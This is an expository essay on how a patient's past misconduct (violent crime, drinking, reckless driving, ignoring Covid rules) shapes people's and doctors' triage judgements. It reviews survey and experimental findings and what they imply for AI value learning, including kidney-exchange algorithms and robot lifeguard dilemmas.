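# How a patient's past misconduct affects moral judgements, and what this means for AI models of human values

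## Choosing between patients, and what a utilitarian rule counts

Hospitals sometimes have fewer donor organs, ventilators or intensive-care beds than patients who need them, and someone has to decide who goes first. Written guidelines for these decisions rest mainly on medical benefit, meaning who is likely to survive and for how long. There is much less agreement about how to choose between patients who would benefit equally. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) cites Australian guidance that in such cases gives priority to vulnerable people, people with dependants and front-line medical workers, and a panel of the American College of Chest Physicians that prefers children and pregnant women. Many members of the public would also consider how the patients have behaved in the past, which is on neither list.

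The simplest case has one kidney and two patients. The kidney matches both equally well, and each patient is expected to live ten more years in reasonable health with the transplant and has a poor outlook without it. They are the same age and neither has dependants. One committed a violent assault years ago and served his sentence, while the other has no such history.

Under a utilitarian rule, the right choice produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's well-being equally. Whichever patient gets the kidney gains ten years and the other gains none, so the total is the same either way and a utilitarian would be content to toss a coin. Many people would not accept a coin toss. In a survey by Chan and colleagues, 46% of UK respondents thought a history of violent crime should count against a patient who needs a ventilator.

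The assault can still matter to a utilitarian, but only as evidence about the future. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the offender, if he lives, has a 2% chance of injuring somebody so badly that the victim loses the equivalent of twenty good years. The expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 years, so giving him the kidney is worth 9.6 years, against 10 for the other patient, and a utilitarian would choose the other patient. If the offender also does volunteer work worth one year of well-being to other people, his total rises to 10.6 and a utilitarian would choose him. The cruelty of the assault and any regret he feels matter only if they change one of these numbers.

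Because the case starts as a tie, even a very small predicted risk that the offender will cause harm is enough to settle it. Picking the other patient therefore doesn't show whether someone thinks the offender deserves less or only wants to avoid that risk.

### Utilitarian, consequentialist, non-consequentialist

A consequentialist judges an act only by the value of its outcome, and utilitarianism is one version of that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of breaking a promise, which a classic utilitarian considers wrong because it will make people unhappy. The fact that someone made the promise last week doesn't count in itself. The assault doesn't count in itself either, because it is in the past and no decision about a kidney can change it.

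Classic utilitarianism combines this with several further claims that a person could accept or reject separately. One is that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The tie in the kidney case depends on this claim, because there would be no tie if a wrongdoer's ten years counted for only eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a roughly similar view, held by some consequentialists, that right acts lead to outcomes in which welfare goes preferentially to people who deserve it. These consequentialists could pass over the offender and remain consequentialists, but they would no longer be following the utilitarian rule. Philosophers call the strategy of rewriting other moral views as rankings of outcomes "consequentializing".

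A non-consequentialist reason for or against an act is one that rests on something other than how good the outcome is, such as a duty, a right or fairness. Some of these reasons count against the offender, such as "he gave up his place in the queue when he attacked someone". Others do not, such as "every patient has an equal right to be considered". A person moved by the equal right might insist on the coin toss, while a utilitarian would merely have no objection to it.

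### Looking forward and looking back

A forward-looking reason uses past conduct to predict what will happen. If a patient has a history of drug abuse, a transplant team may worry that he will not keep up the treatment that protects the new organ. US transplant ethics takes a similar approach to criminals. The ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing holds that being a prisoner should not by itself exclude anyone from consideration for a transplant, in *Convicted Criminals and Transplant Evaluation*, a position statement on the website of the federal health agency HRSA. Transplant teams may consider infections or substance abuse, but should weigh them by their likely effect on the transplant's outcome, whether or not the patient is a prisoner.

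A reason is backward-looking if it bases what others owe a person on that person's past conduct, whatever happens next. For example, someone might say that an offender should wait for treatment because of what he did to his victim, even after learning that he is now too frail to hurt anybody and will follow every medical instruction.

Usually the idea behind such a reason is desert, which is what a person merits because of what he or she has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a claim of desert into three parts: a person, what the person deserves, and a "desert base", the feature that makes the person deserve it. Here they would be the offender, a lower place in the queue and the assault. Many philosophers add that the base must already exist, so a man who will commit a crime next year does not yet deserve punishment for it, even if everyone foresees it. The principle has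 disputed counterexamples, but it helps to distinguish desert from prediction. A forecast that the offender will attack again may be a good reason to protect other people, but on this principle it does not make him deserve anything now.

Researchers can separate backward-looking from forward-looking reasons by asking about them directly or by building cases in which they conflict. *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts*, a survey on rationing healthcare, did both. It asked whether people should bear responsibility for past behaviour "just because that is what they deserve" or because doing so produces better outcomes for society. It also described two patients competing for the same treatment. The first appeared responsible for needing it but was willing to work at getting the most out of it. The second was not responsible but refused an extra measure that would have improved the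 result. Forward-looking reasons favour the first patient, and backward-looking reasons favour the second.

Outside surveys, people often combine the two kinds of reason. Clinicians interviewed for *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly* most often tied a patient's responsibility to prognosis, but some also thought that, when resources are very scarce, treating people who had harmed their own health could be unfair to the others waiting. *Taking Responsibility for Responsibility* suggests that people sometimes cite expected benefit when their real concern is what patients deserve. Its example is the proposal to delay surgery for smokers and obese patients because they would gain too little from it. That claim is probably false, since the operations appear to be cost-effective, and the proposals may withstand criticism only because many people want patients to get what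 they supposedly deserve. This is a guess about motives based on the weakness of an argument, and people also believe weak arguments for innocent reasons.

### Three kinds of past conduct

"Past misconduct" covers cases that differ in how the conduct relates to the patient's need, and the difference affects which reasons are available.

The assault is wrongdoing unrelated to the illness. It is hard to turn into a medical argument because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a violent crime does not directly affect a patient's chance of survival or life expectancy. If the assault counts, it must be because of a wider prediction, such as the danger the patient poses to other people, or because of what the patient deserves.

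One way of holding patients responsible for their illness is to give them lower priority for treatment. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* illustrates this with a patient who needs a liver because of heavy drinking, and who is placed lower on the waiting list than patients whose liver failure has nothing to do with lifestyle. Responsibility for illness, meaning the degree to which a patient's own choices caused the need for treatment, is hard to establish. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, philosophers commonly require that the drinker knew alcohol may lead to liver disease and was able to control the drinking. Addiction puts the second condition in doubt. Even when someone drank knowingly and freely, it can be difficult to show that alcohol caused the disease. Backward-looking and forward-looking reasons are closely related in this case, because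 the drinking that damaged the patient's liver may continue and damage a transplanted one.

Sometimes a patient's misconduct causes an emergency that puts others at risk too. Suppose a driver runs a red light at high speed and hits another car, and both drivers reach a hospital with one free surgical team. Unlike the drinker, who brought on only his own need, the speeding driver also brought on someone else's, and if he had stopped at the light the surgeons would not have had to choose. *Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) discusses related thought experiments, in which the person who could be sacrificed is also the source of the threat to everyone else. Such a person is "far from innocent" and may lose the protection that a bystander normally has, but for a straightforward utilitarian that guilt should be irrelevant. Those cases involve killing someone, which is graver than treating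 someone second, so they apply to the hospital only in part.

A utilitarian treats the assault, the drinking and the red light the same way, by asking what each suggests about the future. People who think about fairness or what each patient deserves may well distinguish between them. Someone could hold that a court has already dealt with the assault and that the drinker was unlucky to become addicted, but that the driver should wait behind the person he hit.

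### Why the trolley problem tests something else

Much of the experimental work on "utilitarian" judgement uses a different puzzle, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. People tend to accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man, although either action kills one person and saves five.

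The versions of the trolley problem differ in how the one death comes about, so the problem tests whether there are things one may not do to a person even to save more people. The kidney case doesn't raise that question, because the surgeon attacks nobody and the patient who misses out is a victim of kidney failure. One patient gets the kidney either way, so a utilitarian, who has a firm answer to both trolley cases, has no preference here. Someone who would never push the man might feel quite sure that the violent offender should wait, and someone who would push him might think the assault irrelevant.

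The difference remains when the puzzle is moved into a hospital. Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19*, asked US participants early in the pandemic about an oxygen tank that could save either one coronavirus patient or five. When the tank was still on its way to the one patient, 87% said that it should go to the five. When he was already using it, 60% said so. The medical setting itself seems to matter, because in a later experiment with a closely matched story, only 65% would redirect a fire engine from a small house fire to a larger one. But the choice in these scenarios is still between one life and five, and the patients' histories play no part.

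Kahane argues that people who give the answers psychologists generally call "utilitarian", such as "sacrifice the one", are not necessarily utilitarians. Ordinary morality gives weight to numbers, especially in emergencies, so a person can favour saving five without holding any theory. A real utilitarian would have to think that sacrificing the one is required, while most people seem to think it is only permitted. A utilitarian would also have to sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one. In some early test dilemmas, researchers even classed as "utilitarian" the view that it is appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would endorse.

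Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, measured two attitudes that utilitarian theory combines, willingness to harm someone for a greater good and equal concern for everyone's well-being. The two were independent in the general population but closely associated among moral philosophers, as one would expect of people who know the theory. There is still some basis for calling people's answers utilitarian, because Kneer and Hannikainen found that both attitudes correlated with answers in trolley-style dilemmas and in triage. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) uses more careful wording. When a grandmother gives a $2,000 prize to a malaria charity instead of paying for her grandson's car repairs, the paper calls her decision "characteristically consequentialist", which describes the option without implying that she is a consequentialist.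 The kidney case needs the same care. Tossing a coin agrees with the utilitarian rule, but the person tossing it may be thinking of equal rights, and a person who refuses may be a utilitarian worried about another assault.

### Learning values from choices

The gap between an answer and the reason for it also affects computer systems that learn from such answers. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices or judgements so that an AI system can act on it. One application is kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm decides who is matched with whom, using priorities that a committee has set ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, instead asked people which patient attributes they accept as grounds for priority,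 estimated a weight for each type of patient from human judgements, and put the weights into the algorithm. People disagree about these priorities, so a system also needs a way to combine conflicting views, a problem that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses. The data often come from pairwise comparisons, survey questions that ask which of two described people should be helped. Few people could say how many points a patient should lose for a past crime, but most can say whom they would treat first, and a statistical model (commonly the Bradley-Terry model) can estimate the scores from many such answers. A comparison also forces a trade-off that a rating scale lets people avoid. Chan and colleagues, who used ratings, found that 43% of respondents gave a patient's disability no weight in either direction, but they concede that some of these respondents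 might have passed over the disabled patient if they had had to choose. Comparisons don't record people's reasons, so a choice against the offender looks the same in the data whether the respondent blamed him or feared what he might do next.

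## What people hold against a patient

The finding that 46% of UK respondents would count a violent crime against a patient comes from the second of two surveys that Chan and colleagues ran in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June, they asked 525 people to list, in their own words, five features of a patient that it would be morally wrong for a doctor to ignore when there are too few ventilators, and five that it would be morally wrong to consider. A coder sorted the answers into categories, placing mentions of children and the elderly under "age". In November and December, a new sample of 505 people rated 30 of these features.

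Most of the open answers concerned medicine. Respondents named age (81%), general health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%) as things to consider. They most often named race as something to ignore (56%). Very few people mentioned crime, with 24 (4.6%) wanting doctors to consider a patient's criminal history and 28 (5.3%) wanting them to ignore it. About 6% wanted doctors to consider whether the patient was responsible for catching the virus.

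### Thirty features on a scale

In the second survey, a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Respondents rated how much each feature of a patient should count for or against them, from +3 (strongly in favour) through 0 (not at all) to -3 (strongly against). The highest averages went to a patient who would die very soon without the ventilator (+2.02) and to a pregnant patient (+1.98). Only five features averaged below zero, and four of those describe something the patient had done.

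| The patient... | Mean rating | Share counting it against the patient | Do most people think it matters? | Does the mean differ from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| committed a violent crime in the past | -0.65 | 46% | yes | yes |
| caught Covid-19 through needless risky activities | -0.41 | 44% | yes | yes |
| is responsible for catching Covid-19 | -0.33 | 39% | divided | yes |
| has a lower chance of surviving even with a ventilator | -0.21 | 51% | yes | not clearly |
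| committed a serious but non-violent crime in the past | -0.03 | 21% | no | no |

The last two columns come from two statistical tests. For the first, the researchers counted a rating of 0 as "irrelevant" and any other rating, positive or negative, as "relevant". They then checked whether the share of "relevant" answers differed from one half by more than chance would explain. For the second, they checked whether the average of the original ratings differed from zero. Testing 30 features at the usual 5% threshold will probably produce a few positive results by luck, so the researchers divided the threshold by 30. A feature passed only if a result that extreme would occur by chance less than 0.17% of the time.

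Violent crime passed the first test because most people thought it relevant, while non-violent crime passed because at least 60% thought it irrelevant. A low chance of survival passed the first test and narrowly failed the second. More people held it against a patient than held a violent crime against one, but 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because such a patient seems worse off. These opposing judgements partly cancelled out, which is why violent crime has the lowest average of the 30 features.

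Respondents split over responsibility for infection. While 44% said it should make no difference, 39% counted it against the patient, and the first test could not establish a majority either way. The average was still clearly below zero because most of those who thought responsibility mattered counted it against the patient. The remaining 17% counted it in the patient's favour. It's hard to see why being at fault for an infection would strengthen anyone's claim to a ventilator, and some of these people may have misread the scale. Others may have wanted to be generous to everybody. Frail patients and physically fit patients both averaged above zero, as did older patients and those with a long life expectancy. If this generosity affected all the answers, an ordinary patient would score slightly above zero, and the violent offender's score of -0.65 would slightly understate how far he falls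 below an ordinary patient.

Catching the virus through "needless risky activities" is close in meaning to being responsible for catching it, but more people (44%) held it against the patient, and a clear majority thought it relevant. The wording may explain the difference, since "needless risky activities" describes reckless behaviour, whereas "responsible" could cover a single careless moment.

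### Features that come to mind and features on a list

Fewer than 5% of people volunteered criminal history as something to consider, but nearly half rated a history of violent crime as counting against the patient once they saw it on a list. The gap was even larger for pregnancy, which 3% volunteered and 86% rated in the patient's favour. The open question measured which factors came to mind, and that is a poor guide to how much people care about them. Age probably came first partly because the instructions used it as an example.

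The two surveys also set different standards. To list criminal history in June, respondents had to believe that ignoring it would be morally wrong and give it one of only five places. In November, respondents could say that it should count "slightly". "Criminal history" also covers very different offences. Chan and colleagues suspected that the 24 people who wanted to consider it were thinking of violent criminals and that the 28 who objected had minor offences in mind, so they separated violent from non-violent crime in the second survey. The gap of 25 percentage points between violent and non-violent crime suggests that they were right to do so.

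But a list can also suggest objections that people would not have raised themselves. Someone who would never have thought of checking a patient's criminal record has to give some answer to "committed a violent crime in the past", and may assume that the researchers had a reason for including it. The 46% are best understood as people who would object to the offender once they knew about his crime, but who may not want hospitals to look for such information.

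Good conduct counted for less than bad conduct. Only 28% gave any credit for valuable past contributions to society, and at least 60% considered them irrelevant.

### How bad the conduct is

If violence makes a crime count more against a patient, a mass shooting should count heavily. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 Californian undergraduates to imagine an emergency department just after a mass shooting. Two patients are in immediate danger of dying from gunshot wounds, and the staff can treat only one of them immediately. In one version, the patients are the gunman and the policeman who shot and stopped him.

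Students rated how "morally deserving" each patient was of immediate care on a scale from 0 to 5. The policeman averaged 4.48 and the gunman 1.90. The gap was much smaller for every other pair. An 8-year-old girl scored 4.36 against 3.28 for an 80-year-old woman, and the student's own teenage daughter scored 4.35 against 3.55 for a girl the student did not know.

Some of the gap between the gunman and the policeman must be a reward for the policeman rather than a penalty for the gunman. Comparing both men with a patient from another pair, who was described only as having a home and averaged 3.84, roughly separates the two effects. The policeman averaged 0.64 more than this patient and the gunman 1.94 less, so about three-quarters of the gap looks like a penalty. The comparison can't show how much of the penalty is for the killing and how much is for causing the shortage, because the gunman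 did both. The same problem arises with the driver who ran the red light.

The students also rated how likely they would be to choose each patient. The gap between the daughter and the stranger grew from 0.80 on the first scale to 1.98 on the second, so students would favour a daughter well beyond what they thought she deserved. The gap between the policeman and the gunman hardly changed (2.58 and 2.66). People seem to recognise that preferring their own child is partiality, but to think that the gunman deserves to come second.

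Much milder misconduct can also count when people choose between two patients. In *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024) gave Americans 19 pairs of patients who needed the last ventilator. The patients differed in one feature, and the instructions stressed that their prognosis was the same. Respondents could choose either patient or leave the decision to chance. When both patients arrived together and one of them evaded taxes, only 42% left it to chance, compared with 50% when the patients differed in whether they were organ donors and 56% when they differed in whether they had a flu vaccination. The researchers suggest that tax evasion counted more against a patient because it breaks the law, while donation and vaccination are personal decisions. Respondents also held heavy drinking against a patient more than excess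 weight, and excess weight more than hereditary diabetes.

The result for tax evasion is surprising given that at least 60% of respondents in the UK survey gave a serious non-violent crime no weight. The countries differ, and "evades taxes" is more specific than "a serious but non-violent crime". Both groups could give a neutral answer, so the Americans were not forced to pick a side. Gradwohl and colleagues think that people's judgements about general principles can differ from their judgements about particular cases, partly because people can use the details of a particular case to justify their preference.

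During the pandemic, misconduct could also mean endangering other people by ignoring the coronavirus rules. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* (Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of imaginary patients and measure how much each one changes people's choices. Patients who had not followed the rules received 31.5 percentage points less support for priority in intensive care than patients who had, which was the largest effect in the experiment. The next largest was for occupation, where an unemployed patient received 23.4 points less support than a nurse.

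### What doctors would count

The rules in Norway and the UK give doctors little room to penalise patients for their lifestyle. Norwegian law bases priority on the severity of the disease, the benefit of treatment and its cost, and two government committees have considered adding patient responsibility and rejected it. NHS guidance warns against unjustifiably disadvantaging patients because of their lifestyle. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* (Everett, Maslen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,141 Norwegian and 428 British doctors about their own opinions. The Norwegian doctors came from a representative panel, and 75% of those invited replied. Only 6% of the invited British doctors replied, so their views may not be typical.

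Forty percent of the British and 37% of the Norwegian doctors agreed with the general statement "Healthcare priority should depend on the patient's personal responsibility for the disease", and about as many disagreed. The researchers then asked which particular factors should lower a patient's priority. More than half of the doctors in both countries chose smoking, excessive drinking and drug abuse, while majorities rejected lack of exercise, poor nutrition and high-risk sports as reasons.

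A doctor can consistently reject the general statement and still want to count smoking, because they may see it as an exception. The form of the questions probably also contributed to the difference in answers. Doctors could answer "neutral" to the general statement, and more than a fifth did, but the list offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know". Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors see a more certain link between disease and smoking, drinking or drugs, and think that patients know about the harm and can avoid it more easily than they can avoid a poor diet, which is often a matter of poverty. This explanation doesn't fit dangerous sports well, since an injured climber generally knew the risk and chose it, and the cause of the injury is rarely in doubt. Some doctors may disapprove of drugs more than of mountaineering, or they may have been thinking of prognosis.

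Other people do not always make the same exception for sport. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* (Winkelhage and Diederich, 2012) cites a national opinion survey in which 74% of respondents wanted to charge extreme athletes more for medical services, compared with 76% for drug users and 68% for smokers. Only 20% of the British and 9% of the Norwegian doctors agreed that patients who are responsible for their disease should pay extra, possibly because rich patients could then buy their way out of the penalty. More of these doctors, 61% and 47%, would give lower priority to patients who had broken an agreement to change their lifestyle.

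Everett and colleagues also described three cases in which two patients need help but only one can get it. In the first, two single people in their forties need the same liver and have waited equally long. One is an alcoholic who has been sober for a year, and the other has a liver disease not caused by their behaviour. Half of the Norwegian doctors chose the second patient and 1% chose the alcoholic; among British doctors the figures were 37% and 4%. The others would toss a coin or did not know.

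In the second case, a doctor must choose whether to go first to a woman who has deliberately injured herself, as she has before, or to a woman who has had an accident with an electric saw. About 70% of the doctors in each country would go to the accident victim first, although some may have thought her injury was more urgent. In the third case, a smoker in otherwise good health and a non-smoker in poor health both need new lungs. The smoker did better than the alcoholic, with 20% of the Norwegian and 25% of the British doctors choosing him, but about twice as many chose the non-smoker. Doctors who passed over the alcoholic or the smoker may have blamed him or expected him to relapse.

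### Scarcity and the order of the questions

Everett and colleagues noticed that support for considering patients' responsibility rose as the resource became scarcer. Among the Norwegian doctors, 37% agreed with the general statement, 43% agreed for expensive treatment and 52% for scarce organs. The British figures (40%, 39% and 44%) rose only at the last step, and only slightly. Scarcity may not be the only reason, since some doctors may have worried about damage to the new organ.

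The Norwegian figures come from 2014, which turned out to be an unusual year. *How stable are moral judgements?* (Bringedal and Rø, 2024) compared answers from the same panel in 2008, 2014 and 2021, with between 1,072 and 1,617 doctors replying each time.

| Share of doctors who would count it | UK, 2018 | Norway, 2008 | Norway, 2014 | Norway, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the disease, in general | 40% | 17% | 37% | 14% |
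| Responsibility, for expensive treatment | 39% | roughly half of 2014 | 43% | roughly half of 2014 |
| Responsibility, for scarce organs | 44% | 19% | 52% | 22% |
| Smoking | over 50% | 42% | 60% | 44% |

Bringedal and Rø found no event in Norway that would explain why agreement doubled and then fell back. The most likely cause is the order of the questionnaire, since 2014 was the only year when the doctors read the three cases before the statements. After choosing between two dying patients, they may have found it more natural to think of responsibility as a reason, even for ordinary care.

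The 520 doctors who answered in all three years gave much the same pattern of answers as everyone else, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. Many of them must have moved towards counting responsibility in 2014 and away from it again by 2021.

The British doctors answered the same questions and considered the same cases, so Bringedal and Rø suspect that the cases raised the British figures too. This is less certain, because Everett and colleagues list the cases after the statements when describing their questionnaire. If the British doctors read the cases last, the cases could not have influenced their answers to the statements, and 40% would be a fair measure of opinion among those who replied.

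In every year, far more doctors supported counting smoking than supported the general statement, even when they had read no cases first (42% against 17% in 2008, and 44% against 14% in 2021). More also agreed in every year when the question was about scarce organs than when it was about healthcare in general, although the difference was only two points in 2008 and eight in 2021. Scarcity seems to make doctors more willing to count responsibility, but its effect is small compared with that of reading three dramatic cases first.

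None of the questionnaires defined "lower priority", which could mean a longer wait, a different treatment or no treatment. Some doctors who agreed may have had only a modest delay in mind, and agreement would probably have been lower if doctors had been told that the patient might die.

### Who is answering

In 2021 the Norwegian doctors who most often agreed with counting a patient's responsibility were younger, male or working in hospitals. Bringedal and Rø think that general practitioners are more reluctant because they know their patients better and see how many causes an illness can have. When British doctors were asked what causes unhealthy behaviour, they attributed about 40% to upbringing and surroundings, 34% to free choice and 27% to biology. So doctors can want to count responsibility even if they think free choice explains only about a third of unhealthy behaviour.

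British doctors who were more willing to accept harming someone for a greater good were also more likely to agree with each statement about holding patients responsible. Equal concern for everyone's well-being, the other half of what Kahane and colleagues measured, was related only to support for extra charges. Everett and colleagues guess that doctors who are more accepting of such harm expect penalties to deter unhealthy behaviour, which would be a forward-looking reason for holding patients responsible.

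Respondents' own behaviour matters too. In the American study, people favoured the cooperative patient whether or not they had cooperated themselves, for example by getting vaccinated, but those who had cooperated did so more strongly.

The public is also less united than the largest figures suggest. In *Public Opinion on Priorities Toward Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, a nationwide survey, most respondents thought that smoking and drug abuse should not affect who gets a ventilator. Winkelhage and Diederich mention another national survey in which only 3% considered health behaviour important in allocating medical services. In their own study, 120 people in the German city of Bremen ranked 16 imaginary patients by priority. Each patient was described by six characteristics, including a healthy or unhealthy lifestyle, but age, severity of illness and expected improvement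 influenced the ranking most. People may treat an unhealthy lifestyle as important when asked about it alone, but give it much less weight when they also have to consider a patient's other characteristics.

### When people have time to discuss it

Chan and colleagues point out that their respondents might have answered differently if they had heard arguments and discussed the issue. Participants in a Canadian study, *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024), did both. The study brought together 47 members of the public from Ontario and Quebec, none of them healthcare workers, for two online sessions in 2022. On the first day, experts explained how hospitals would ration intensive care, and the participants questioned them. A week later, the participants deliberated for half a day.

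At first many of them avoided the question and said that governments should pay for more beds. Most then agreed that hospitals should save as many lives as possible by giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival. The official protocols in both provinces are based on the same principle. Ontario's protocol breaks ties at random. Quebec's first uses stage of life and whether the patient is a front-line health worker, then chance. Neither protocol uses past misconduct to break a tie.

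The participants still argued about it, mostly in connection with vaccination. One thought people who refused a vaccine they could have had were reckless towards everyone else, but would have exempted Indigenous people, who had good reason to distrust the government. Another found it hard to feel sympathy for patients with "self-inflicted" problems and to treat them like anybody else.

Others objected on grounds that the surveys rarely bring out. One participant, who had had four vaccine doses, thought it simply wrong to deny care to unvaccinated people and pointed out that hospitals treat drunk drivers. Another imagined a man who crashes while speeding and arrives unconscious. This participant doubted that it was the medical team's job to find out why the accident happened, and thought it better that they didn't. Someone could object to making doctors investigate and still believe that the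 driver deserves to wait.

The group did not agree on personal responsibility, and the researchers did not count how many people took each side. With 47 participants, a count would have been weak evidence of what Canadians in general think. The disagreement doesn't seem to be just a product of hasty answers, because it persisted after a day of expert explanation and a morning of discussion.

### How many people give past conduct no weight

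Probably about two in five people would ignore a patient's violent crime. With 505 respondents, the first statistical test in the UK survey could give a result as strong as the one for violent crime only if at least about 59% called the crime relevant, so at most 41% gave it no weight. If 17% counted it in the patient's favour, as happened with responsibility for infection, that share would be 37%. The 41% limit also applies to needless risk-taking.

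Forty-four percent of people would ignore a patient's responsibility for their infection, and at least 60% would ignore a serious non-violent crime. The share of Americans who left the decision to chance covered a similar range, from 42% when one patient had evaded taxes to 56% when the difference was flu vaccination.

The proportion of doctors is harder to estimate. In each country, 37–38% disagreed with the general statement, but some of them must then have said that smoking or drinking should count. The liver case may be a better guide, because a doctor who tosses a coin there gives the drinking no weight in that decision. The coin toss was chosen by 27% of the British and 22% of the Norwegian doctors, and a further 32% and 25% did not know what they would do.

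Only 4.2% of respondents left every decision to chance across all 19 American pairs, so very few refused to distinguish between patients at all. Those pairs also covered age, jobs and family, so the 4.2% excludes anyone who ignored every misdeed but preferred, for example, a mother of young children.

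## When fault is weighed against the number of lives

When two patients compete for one kidney, the surgeons save one of them either way, so holding a crime against one patient doesn't change the number of deaths. But when the choice is between one innocent person and two guilty people, putting the innocent person first means one more person dies.

Caution about the future is also a much weaker explanation of such a choice. In the kidney case, a 2% chance that the offender would deprive a victim of twenty good years was enough to break the tie. Suppose instead that two such offenders compete with one innocent patient, and each of the three would gain ten years. A utilitarian would save the offenders unless she expected them to deprive other people of more than ten years in total. For that, each offender would need to have more than a 25% chance of depriving a victim of twenty years (2 × 0.25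 × 20 = 10).

However, a choice between saving one patient and saving two offenders shows only whether an objection to the crime outweighs the extra life. Someone who holds the crime against the offenders but cares more about the extra life will save the two, just like someone who ignores the crime. Even a slight objection can show up when the choice is between one patient and one offender.

### The fisherman and the motorboaters

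*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) presents this choice in a story set in a future where robots do many jobs, including rescue work. On a cold autumn day, two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three end up in the water, and the fisherman drifts away from the other two. A lifeguard, who is human in some versions and a robot in others, sees the accident and has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Like the driver who ran the red light, the motorboaters have endangered someone else as well as themselves.

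Both options in the story are active rescues, whereas most versions of the trolley problem include the option of doing nothing. If people criticise a robot for letting a trolley kill five workmen, they may object to the number of deaths or to the robot's inaction.

Sundvall and colleagues ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total, plus a web survey that about 19,000 people answered. Participants judged a decision that the lifeguard had made or might make, rather than choosing whom to save themselves. People can find a rescue acceptable without thinking they would have done the same, and they may forgive a lifeguard for a decision they would not want as a general rule.

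In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults each read about one decision by either a human or a robot lifeguard. They rated the decision on five statements, such as "The decision is morally acceptable", and the researchers averaged the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7. The robot's decision scored 1.01 points higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the gap was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

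When participants judged the human lifeguard, the motorboaters' fault may have cancelled out the advantage of saving an extra life. If participants had considered only the number of lives, they should have approved more of saving the two motorboaters than the one fisherman, and on average they did not. But only about 54 people read each version, and the true gap in approval could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.18 points in the motorboaters' favour to 0.80 in the fisherman's.

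The table shows how much more participants approved of saving the innocent party in this and later studies. Cohen's d is the difference in approval divided by a measure of how much the answers vary. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Study | Participants | Lifeguard | Gap in favour of the innocent, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 Finnish speakers | robot | 1.01 | 0.60 |
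| 1 | | human | 0.31 (may be chance) | 0.17 |
| 2b | 266 Finnish speakers | human-shaped robot | 1.36 | 0.61 |
| 2b | | drone | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 2b | | human | 0.39 (may be chance) | 0.19 |
| 3 | about 19,000 web visitors | robot | 3.38 | 1.89 |
| 4a | 912 English speakers | robot and human combined | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4b | 811 Czech speakers | robot and human combined | 1.63 | 1.59 |

The Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio hosted Study 3, the web survey. The rescuer was always a robot, and visitors rated both possible rescues from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 7 ("very acceptable"). Saving the fisherman averaged 6.32 and saving the two motorboaters 2.94. Almost three-quarters of visitors gave the top rating to saving the fisherman, while 37% gave the bottom rating to saving the motorboaters. Anyone who visited the website could answer, so the respondents may not be typical of Finns.

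In Studies 4a and 4b, half of the participants read a version in which the fisherman was drunk and the two motorboaters were sober, so saving the innocent also saved more people. The gaps in the table average over both versions. Even so, participants in Study 4a preferred a human lifeguard to save the innocent party whether that was one person or two, whereas the human lifeguard's choice had made no clear difference in the first experiment. The later participants rated both rescues one after the other, and the comparison may have made the drunkenness stand out more.

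### How much the second life counted

Study 4a also lets us compare fault and number directly, because the researchers varied which boat was to blame. Whether the lifeguard saved the guilty or the innocent accounted for about 42% of the variation in how acceptable people found the decision, setting aside the experiment's other factors. The number saved, one or two, accounted for less than 2%. Fault mattered less to the Czech participants (24%) and number mattered more (5%), but fault still had a much larger effect.

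Participants still gave some weight to the second life. In Study 2c, the researchers removed one of the motorboaters, so that either choice would save one person. Whether the guilty or the innocent person was saved then accounted for 46% of the variation in approval, compared with 7% to 17% in the three experiments that set two drunken motorboaters against one fisherman. The comparison is rough, because the participants in Study 2c were English speakers and the others were Finnish speakers. Study 2c also tested whether people were siding with a poor fisherman against rich boat owners. They approved of saving the fisherman slightly more (by 0.43 points) when the motorboater seemed to be of high social status, but they clearly preferred to save the fisherman either way.

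The number of lives mattered most when neither party was more to blame than the other. In Study 5, 915 English speakers read either that the people operating both boats were drunk or that sudden waves had made two careful crews collide. Participants now found it more acceptable to save the two motorboaters than the fisherman, reversing the earlier pattern. This held whether everyone was drunk or sober, and whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot. The number of people saved accounted for about 16% of the variation in judgements, far more than in the experiments where one party was to blame.

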